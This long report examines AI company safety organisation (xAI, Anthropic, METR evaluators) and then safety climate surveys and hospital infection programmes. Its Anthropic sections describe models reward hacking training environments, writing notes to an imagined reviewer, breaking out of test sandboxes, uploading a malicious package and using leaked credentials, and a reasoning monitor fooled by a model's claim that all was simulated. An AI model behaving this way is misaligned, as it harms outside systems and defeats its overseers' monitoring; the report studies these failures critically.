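In a farewell post, Norman Mu, who says he led xAI's safety team, listed the team's achievements as the company's first official risk management framework, its first model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) and its first rounds of safety training. By mid-February 2026 he had left, as had Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder senior to these specialists, led both research and safety, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). He left in the week of the reorganisation.

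In February 2025 xAI published a first draft of the framework that covered only models it was not yet developing. It promised an update within three months but took six. The version that xAI (2025) published in August set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

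Numerical limits let outsiders check whether a company has kept its word. The second limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. But xAI exceeded it the following week when it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In the model card, xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but did not directly acknowledge exceeding the limit.

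Those reasons have some merit, because a weak model that lies may do less harm than a strong one. But a coding model runs commands on people's computers, where a false report that the tests have passed could do real damage. The bigger problem is how xAI made the exception. It set a limit, exceeded it within days and explained in general terms why that did not matter. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, by contrast, required senior executives to accept the risk before a product could ship without meeting the required standard.

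### Failures before the reorganisation

Most of the incidents that critics cite against xAI happened before February 2026. In February 2025 users noticed that somebody had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer at the time, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. He said xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should" (Fortune, 2025). In May Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the usual review. It promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

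On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. On 9 July it launched Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and risks, but it did not answer questions about whether a report existed, according to a second Fortune article in July 2025. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had run the safety tests. xAI published a model card in August.

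The most serious episode began in late December. Ha reported in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (2026) that users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and that it produced more than a million sexualised images, some of them of children. In January, India sent a formal order, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Union opened investigations, and California told xAI to stop, according to Blasting News' *xAI* (2026). X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

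The February reorganisation cannot have caused any of this. Mu's team existed when xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty, which fits Musk's view of a safety department as powerless. But Musk ran the company and could have given the team power.

The images are harder to interpret. Field's first source partly blamed Grok's turn towards sexual content on the loss of the safety team. If that is right, xAI lost the team before it redrew its organisation chart, and the images are some evidence of what happens without specialists. They are not proof, because the second source said that Musk wanted Grok "more unhinged", and even a full team might have failed to dissuade him.

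xAI had a theory of how it would catch such problems. In the August framework it argued that Grok's presence on X exposed the model to public scrutiny, which let staff notice risks and respond quickly. This extends "everyone" to the users, and it worked tolerably well for the instruction about Musk and Trump, where xAI could undo the mistake in minutes. It is a poor way to find out that a model will undress strangers, because the harm is done by the time anyone complains. It also cannot reveal what people do in private conversations, as xAI acknowledged in the same document.

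### How Tesla and SpaceX manage safety

Musk's claim that his other companies have no safety team is false in the ordinary sense of the words. The blogger he was answering pointed out that Tesla has an Environmental, Health and Safety team. SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, which checks that a rocket and its cargo are ready to fly. In 2021, SpaceX made Bill Gerstenmaier, who had run human spaceflight at NASA, its vice-president for "build and flight reliability". Musk may have meant that neither company puts all its safety work in a single department. That claim is more defensible, but it does not justify having no safety specialists.

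Dragon is his best example. By the time of his post, it had carried astronauts for nearly six years without a death, and it had brought home the two astronauts who had flown up on Starliner. But NASA also judged Dragon's safety. It required the estimated chance of losing a crew to be no worse than 1 in 270 per mission, certified the capsule in November 2020, and reviews readiness before each NASA crew flies. NASA bought Starliner under the same kind of contract, though, and Boeing delivered a much worse capsule. NASA's supervision therefore cannot explain all of SpaceX's success, and SpaceX's own engineers deserve a good deal of the credit.

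SpaceX has sometimes been less careful without a customer like NASA. In December 2020 it launched a prototype of its Starship rocket without showing the FAA, which licenses launches, that the risk to the public was within the legal limit. The FAA stopped SpaceX from running tests at the site if they could endanger the public until the company had investigated, and made it review its safety culture.

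Neither test results nor fatal crash rates establish that Tesla makes "the safest car". Its cars do very well in crash tests, and in 2022 the Model Y received the highest score for safety-assistance technology from ANCAP, the Australasian testing body, according to WhichCar's *Tesla*. But a 2024 study by the car-sales site iSeeCars put Tesla's rate of fatal crashes at about twice the US average for all brands. Tesla disputed the mileage estimates behind that figure, and a fatal crash rate also reflects who drives a car and how fast.

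American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla has more freedom than SpaceX has when flying NASA's astronauts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards. In December 2023, after NHTSA investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings. NHTSA can also block unusual designs. In 2025 Tesla still needed an exemption to sell a car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to ZME Science's *Musk's DOGE fires federal office that regulates Tesla's self-driving cars*. The title refers to job cuts by the government cost-cutting group that Musk led at the time, which show that outside checks can weaken too.

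In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported worker injuries at SpaceX, including amputations and one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. By Reuters' count, SpaceX's site near Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with an industry average of 0.8. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively. The injuries count against the idea that everyone at SpaceX treats every kind of safety as their job. They do not show that Dragon is dangerous to fly in, just as BP's low injury rate did not show that its refineries were safe from explosions.

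The table compares the outside checks on the three companies' products.

| Product | Who outside the company can block it before use | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon with a NASA crew | NASA, and the FAA for the launch | NASA and the FAA |
| A Tesla | Nobody for an ordinary model; NHTSA for a design that breaks its standards | NHTSA, which can force a recall |
| Grok | Nobody, although a US government office gets early access by agreement | Regulators and courts, under laws that differ by country |

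In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft said they would let the Commerce Department's AI centre review their models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The companies also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong. If a Falcon 9 rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket, its customer's satellite and probably some future business, so an engineer who cares only about the company's success still has a strong reason to prevent it. When Grok edited a photograph to undress a stranger, the user got what he had asked for, and the person in the photograph was harmed. A company can rely on everyone's ordinary motives only when safety and commercial success coincide, and it needs another way to prevent harm in other cases.

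In its August 2025 framework, xAI had itself warned against comparing AI too closely with rockets. It wrote that AI was harder to manage than fields such as aerospace engineering because people could use a model in more ways than anyone could anticipate.

### Owners, stop authority, records and consequences

A company that makes everyone responsible for safety has to replace several things a safety department would provide. Each risk needs a named owner, so that a worrying result reaches someone who must act on it. Someone needs the authority to stop work. The company needs records of what it tested and decided, and people need to be rewarded or penalised for how well they do safety work. Without these, shared responsibility becomes diffuse, as it did when Ana's warning went unanswered.

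xAI has promised the first of these. In its latest framework, dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) describes "risk owners" who must reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for serious incidents. Only xAI's staff need to know who they are. But owners have to stay long enough to understand their risks, and xAI has lost people quickly. By March 2026 only two of its 12 co-founders remained besides Musk, if one follows the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since SpaceX bought the company, according to Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. Each departure can leave a risk with no owner until someone reassigns it.

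xAI's rules on stopping are stronger on paper than they were in 2025. The company now says it must evaluate a model before public release, will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and may shut down a running system that has become too dangerous. Who at xAI makes these decisions matters a great deal, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five developers, including xAI, sometimes lacked clear decision authority.

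Field's first source said that many decisions about what to release happened in a group chat that included the whole company and Musk. This sounds like the launch channel where Ana posted her result, except that the company's owner is reading it and can settle in seconds what 140 colleagues would leave undecided. However, an engineer who objects must do so in front of him, and the second source said that people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". According to WhichCar, former Tesla employees have similarly said that Musk overruled engineers who objected to removing radar sensors from the cars. If these accounts are right, responsibility for safety at xAI rested mainly with Musk.

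The records are incomplete. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed model card for each frontier model, but Grok 4 had none for its first six weeks. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, claims that Grok 4.5 also launched without one in July 2026. The article appeared on a site that seems to publish machine-written news, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, xAI repeated the omission little more than a week after its new framework took effect.

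The most detailed evidence of the consequences is a lawsuit that Devin Kim filed in June 2026, days after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, named him its president. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He alleges that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety measures he proposed for Grok and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. These are one side's claims, and xAI and SpaceX had not responded when Reuters reported them.

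Kim says in the suit that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. If that is true, the weak point was the reporting line, since Ba, like Glaese at OpenAI, was responsible for both research and safety. Making safety everyone's job does not solve that problem, because employees still report to a manager. A month before the dismissal, xAI had promised in its framework to let employees report breaches anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. That promise would have been of little use to Kim, because his boss already knew about his objections.

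xAI still says that it is hiring safety researchers. One advertisement, for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Bastrop, Texas, shows that it has also wanted dedicated safety staff of another kind. The job involved weekend shifts and exposure to violent threats and pornography, so it was probably about moderating what people do with xAI's products. xAI has closed the advertisement, which could mean that it filled the post or gave up on it. A moderator can remove an abusive image and ban the user who made it, but someone else has to test the image generator before launch and be able to hold it back.

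## Anthropic: reassigning engineers to safety and security work

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the kind of specialist safety teams that Musk dismissed as a "fake department". In April 2026 it also gave security work to much of the rest of the company, reassigning about 150 product engineers and pausing most new features. In July it discovered that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that this effort had not covered. Nearly everything known about the April effort comes from Anthropic, and news reports mostly repeat its account.

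### Specialists, an officer and a list of deadlines

Anthropic's alignment team studies whether models behave as intended, and its Frontier Red Team tests them for dangerous abilities. Other specialists build filters that block misuse, check the tasks used in training, or protect the company's systems from attack. Anthropic says little publicly about who these teams report to or who sets their budgets.

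Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's rules for developing powerful models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough to go ahead. McCandlish also leads "much of our safety work", he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so he has to judge his own teams' work. A founder can delay a launch more easily than most employees, but he presumably also owns a large stake in a company that is about to go public.

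Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on Risk Reports, which estimate how dangerous the company's models are, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says in the roadmap that many of the goals require departments to work together across reporting lines, and it hopes that stating them publicly will act as a "forcing function". One goal, due by January 2027, is to keep a central record of all critical AI development at the company and have AI search it for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. A safety team would need help from the engineers who run the systems to do this.

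All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so an engineer can see when the company has missed a date. The board can also read it, as can the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. The public version does not name a person responsible for each goal.

Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, as Microsoft does with its security initiative, but some of what it reports is unflattering. In October 2026 it retired its main alignment goal and admitted that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That could mean the existing reviews are good, or that both miss the same problems.

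### The April reassignment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, gives the fullest account of the spring. In early April the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale the old access controls were not designed for. The team then directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

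The 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks for rewards. Together they reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to customer data or to the models themselves. They also set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

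Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. One criterion might be that no internal service accepts unidentified connections. A team that overlooked one such service would then have to stay on security work, whereas with a fixed end date it could leave once the date came, even with that service still running. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said who decided that a team had met them, which matters because everyone involved had a reason to want the product engineers back.

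Reassigning product engineers to security work has some of the advantages of embedding, because they know which old services are still running and what depends on them. But they are not security specialists, and their reassignment was temporary. The lasting benefit has to come from the new controls and any habits the engineers took back with them.

Security teams rarely set priorities for a whole company. Most of the responsible AI specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to rely on persuasion. Anthropic does not say who approved the reassignment, but the security team almost certainly needed the agreement of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to move 150 engineers. The episode therefore shows that the team could win his support in April, but not that it had authority of its own.

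Some earlier evidence supports the company's account. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September, explaining in the roadmap that it wanted the resources for broader hardening. This entry is also Anthropic's own and does not mention the 150 engineers, but it is dated nearly three months before the company disclosed any incident. It also shows that some of the resources came from other safety work.

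### A month without changes to training environments

Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a practice task with automatic scoring. For example, a model might have to repair a faulty program and earn points when the program passes its tests. If the model can edit the tests, it can earn the points without repairing anything, and training will then teach it to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking.

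In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than the company's monitors and human reviewers could check them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it is thinking.

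During the freeze, the builders of each environment tested and repaired it. Separate quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and every repaired environment had to be certified again before returning to training. In the banks' terms, the builders were the first line of defence and these teams were the second.

Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The search was worth doing, because the usual checks had missed many faults. Anthropic has not published a later figure that would show whether the new review works better.

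Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 180 sound ones. Two out of three warnings are then false, and reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss one in five of the correct warnings, 18 flawed environments go back into training, more than the 10 that the monitor missed.

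Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It has not said whether the reviewers who dismissed warnings were independent of the people who built the environments. If they were not, their position resembled that of Boeing's certifiers, whose own managers could want a part approved. If they were independent, they more likely dismissed warnings because they had too much work and saw too many false alarms, and changing whom they report to would not help.

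To find out how much flawed training environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that real models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. None of the company's publicly available models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations, and Anthropic believes that its spring repairs are a major reason for the difference. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce a dangerous model. But the model was trained only on flawed environments, so the experiment does not show how much safer the released models became when Anthropic repaired the flawed tenth of their environments.

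### What the effort missed

Anthropic says its spring work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most tests, it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests that day and found three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's 30 July account. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

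Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August it realised that it had overlooked a set of them, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, from July, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing this, and reckless in pursuing their task. Its audits before release had not revealed that misbehaviour this serious was possible.

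Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained about the delay in a letter to Amodei on 2 September. Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident then known had happened in April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. He wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident, which Anthropic disclosed a week later, strengthens his point because it went unnoticed for about seven months. Casar also said the company had not answered his question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had been responsible for checking the network logs.

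That question matters because two companies shared the work. Irregular built the tests, and Anthropic supplied models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Each could reasonably have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Reorganising either company would not necessarily have removed this diffusion of responsibility between them.

Anthropic had a similar gap with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, for eleven months to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside workers rated and tested Claude. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, in many cases poorly. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations,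 and staff read the 62 suspicious ones that they could not explain as deliberate testing. They found no clear misuse, but the company said that discovering the gap made it more likely that it had similar gaps it did not know about.

Closing the internet connection would not have solved the whole problem, as a separate incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

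Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. They must also tell the model plainly what it may not do, and run a monitor that can end the test. Anthropic has built similar monitors for its own tests and training. When it replayed the July incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

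Newer models have done much better in the company's tests. Anthropic ran several of them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from April's repairs, because Mythos 5, the worst of the three, was released in June, after the freeze.

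### Disagreement over the risk level

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

The evidence that people inside the company disagreed about this comes from a review by a copy of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed it in the report. According to the review, the decision to raise the level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified, and objected that Anthropic had removed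 all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them, for lack of time.

A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, as the review acknowledged, but it had seen messages that no journalist has. If its account is right, senior staff could argue for a higher rating and win, whereas NASA's engineers did not win their argument during Columbia's flight. However, Anthropic gave up little by changing "very low" to "low". The argument would have been a better test of the company's structure if the higher rating had delayed a launch.

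### Paused features and a dropped pledge

Pausing most new features put Anthropic at a disadvantage in competing with OpenAI for customers. After the July incidents, Anthropic also temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed.

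But in February, two months before the reassignment, Anthropic had weakened its best-known promise, a 2023 policy commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop on their own, the least careful ones set the pace, and those who stopped lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

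This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for dangerous releases by rivals. But the leading companies are usually close together, so the condition for a pause will rarely hold. The new wording also leaves more to executives' judgement when a pause would be most expensive. Anthropic did pause some work in the summer without a clear lead, but its August account describes this as a choice to put safety ahead of speed and cites no requirement in the policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), called such pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

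None of this seems to have slowed Anthropic's progress on its models. METR studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The April effort mostly took engineers away from products, and the summer pause applied only to some environments, so Anthropic could keep improving its models during both.

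In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with the reasoning behind the February change. Anthropic was preparing at the time for what might be the largest share sale ever. Investors may prefer a careful company, but they will also want to know how soon the next model will be released.

### Outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or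 the design of the models.

Like embedded practitioners, these evaluators work close to the systems they assess, but they report to and are paid by another organisation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its staff can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms seem better than those Anthropic first wanted.

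Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so it could replace a difficult one. The announced terms give no evaluator the authority to stop a launch.

Earlier work by METR suggests that outsiders can find problems a company has missed. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR also reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review.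 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Redactions mattered much more in the study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made their work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons may be sincere, but readers cannot tell which one applied to a given redaction.

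The same study led to a disagreement about Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring that its threshold for automated research had been reached, a decision Mowshowitz disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Until then, the evaluators who have seen the most evidence can publicly disagree with Anthropic's reading of it, but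 Anthropic decides what its thresholds mean.

METR is also investigating the four incidents, under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement, announced on 9 September, ran for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates did not include a report on the incidents, but the list may be incomplete, since it also omits METR's published investigation of OpenAI. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

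## Measuring safety culture in hospitals, nuclear plants and AI companies

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study models and the evidence about their dangers, rather than whether engineers there would feel safe delaying a launch. Hospitals and nuclear plants have asked their own staff similar questions for many years, usually with a safety climate survey. Hospitals also count infections, which gives researchers an unusually good way to check whether work on safety culture made anyone safer.

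### How a climate survey works

A typical survey has a few dozen statements, and staff mark how much they agree with each. Many hospitals use the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which derives from a questionnaire for airline crews. One of its statements is "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient." Other statements in such surveys are negative, such as one saying that managers want people to work faster under pressure even if it means taking shortcuts. Mixing the two kinds exposes anyone who ticks "agree" for every statement. Analysts reverse the scores for the negative statements, combine related statements into scales such as teamwork, and usually convert the result to a score out of 100.

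Small changes in survey wording matter. Nearly everyone at an AI company would agree that "delaying a launch for safety is acceptable here", because it is a statement of principle. Responses to "I could ask for a delay without harming my career" are more useful because that statement is about consequences.

Survey results also depend on who replied. *Safety Culture in Australian Intensive Care Units* reports 672 replies from ten units, a response rate of 50.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of the people who replied to such a survey agreed with a statement, the true figure for everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 30 per cent, if none of the others agreed, to about 80 per cent, if all of them did. The truth is probably well inside that range, but people often skip surveys because they are too busy or don't believe the promise of anonymity, and both groups may know a good deal about pressure.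 Nurses sent at least three-quarters of the Australian replies and doctors only 13 per cent, so an overall average would mostly reflect the nurses' answers.

Analysts also check whether team members agree with one another. One common index compares the spread of their answers with what random answers would produce. On a scale from 1 to 5, random answers have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 2, and the index is 1 minus the team's variance divided by 2. A team that answers 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 has a mean of 4, a variance of 0.4 and an index of 0.8. A team that answers 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5 also has a mean of 4, but its variance is 2.4 and its index is -0.2. Researchers often require an index of at least 0.7 before they treat the average as a description of the team. The second team's average hides a sharp disagreement, and the person who answered 1 may be the only member who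 has ever tried to stop something they thought was unsafe.

### A good average and a frightened team

Suppose the invented company where Ana works asks its 200 employees whether they could request a launch delay without harming their careers.

| Team | Staff | Replies | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineering | 70 | 60 | 56 (93%) |
| Research | 48 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Sales and support | 42 | 35 | 33 (94%) |
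| Administration | 18 | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Release testing | 22 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Whole company | 200 | 160 | 141 (88%) |

The chief executive could truthfully tell the board that 88 per cent of staff feel free to ask for a delay. But the testers are the people most likely to need one, and eight of the ten who replied do not feel free to ask. If all ten had felt free to ask, the company's figure would have been only five points higher, at 93 per cent. The salespeople affect the average more, although they never have to delay anything. The board should also worry that more than half the testers did not reply.

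A second survey could show a higher score even if nothing had improved. Suppose four of the eight unhappy testers leave during the year, and their replacements, who have never argued about a launch, all agree with the statement. If the other six answer as before, the team's score rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Comparing surveys over time is useful only if the analysts know who has joined and left, and if the questions stay the same.

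Reporting results by team is the obvious remedy, but it works least well for the small specialist teams that matter most in an AI company. To protect anonymity, organisations often withhold results for groups smaller than about five or ten people, so a safety team of six may be reported only as part of a larger department.

Huang, Clermont and Sexton (2007), in *Perceptions of safety culture vary across the intensive care units*, surveyed four intensive care units in one hospital. Perceptions of safety culture varied widely between the units, so a hospital-wide average would not have described any of them well.

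Even a careful safety culture questionnaire can give consistent results year after year while mainly recording whether people like their boss. Kho (2005), in *Safety Climate Survey*, compared three such questionnaires in four intensive care units and called for more rigorous evaluation of them. That year Pronovost and Sexton (2005), in *Assessing safety culture*, described safety culture as perhaps a necessary precursor to safer care. The main body that accredits American hospitals was then turning to annual assessments of safety culture, so hospitals were adopting the measure while researchers were still working out how far to trust it. The best test is whether patients come to less harm where the scores are better, or after they improve.

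### Michigan's intensive care units

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein, often to deliver drugs. Germs can enter the blood along it, and by one estimate the resulting infections killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States. In October 2003 hospitals in Michigan launched a safety programme called Keystone, partly to prevent these infections.

*Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* describes a central team of two critical care clinicians, hosted by the state's hospital association. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work locally, and a hospital executive and an infection-control specialist joined them. The local leaders had much the same role as Microsoft's champions but more support, with a conference call every other week, coaching from the research staff and a statewide meeting twice a year.

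*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes five precautions that staff in intensive care units had to follow: washing their hands, covering the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart, and staff used a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. This authority to stop work was narrow, but everyone knew in advance exactly what would trigger it. Units received their infection counts every month and their infection rates every quarter.

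Of 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 reported data. Pronovost and colleagues found that the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. A catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. After 18 months the median was still zero, and the mean had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4.

The zero slightly overstates the improvement. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in a quarter. Even with a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average only 0.7 infections a quarter and have about an even chance of recording none. Half the units could therefore report zero in any quarter while patients continued to get infections. The improvement was still large. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, the researchers estimated that the final infection rate was about a third of the starting rate, with a plausible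 range from just under a quarter to a half.

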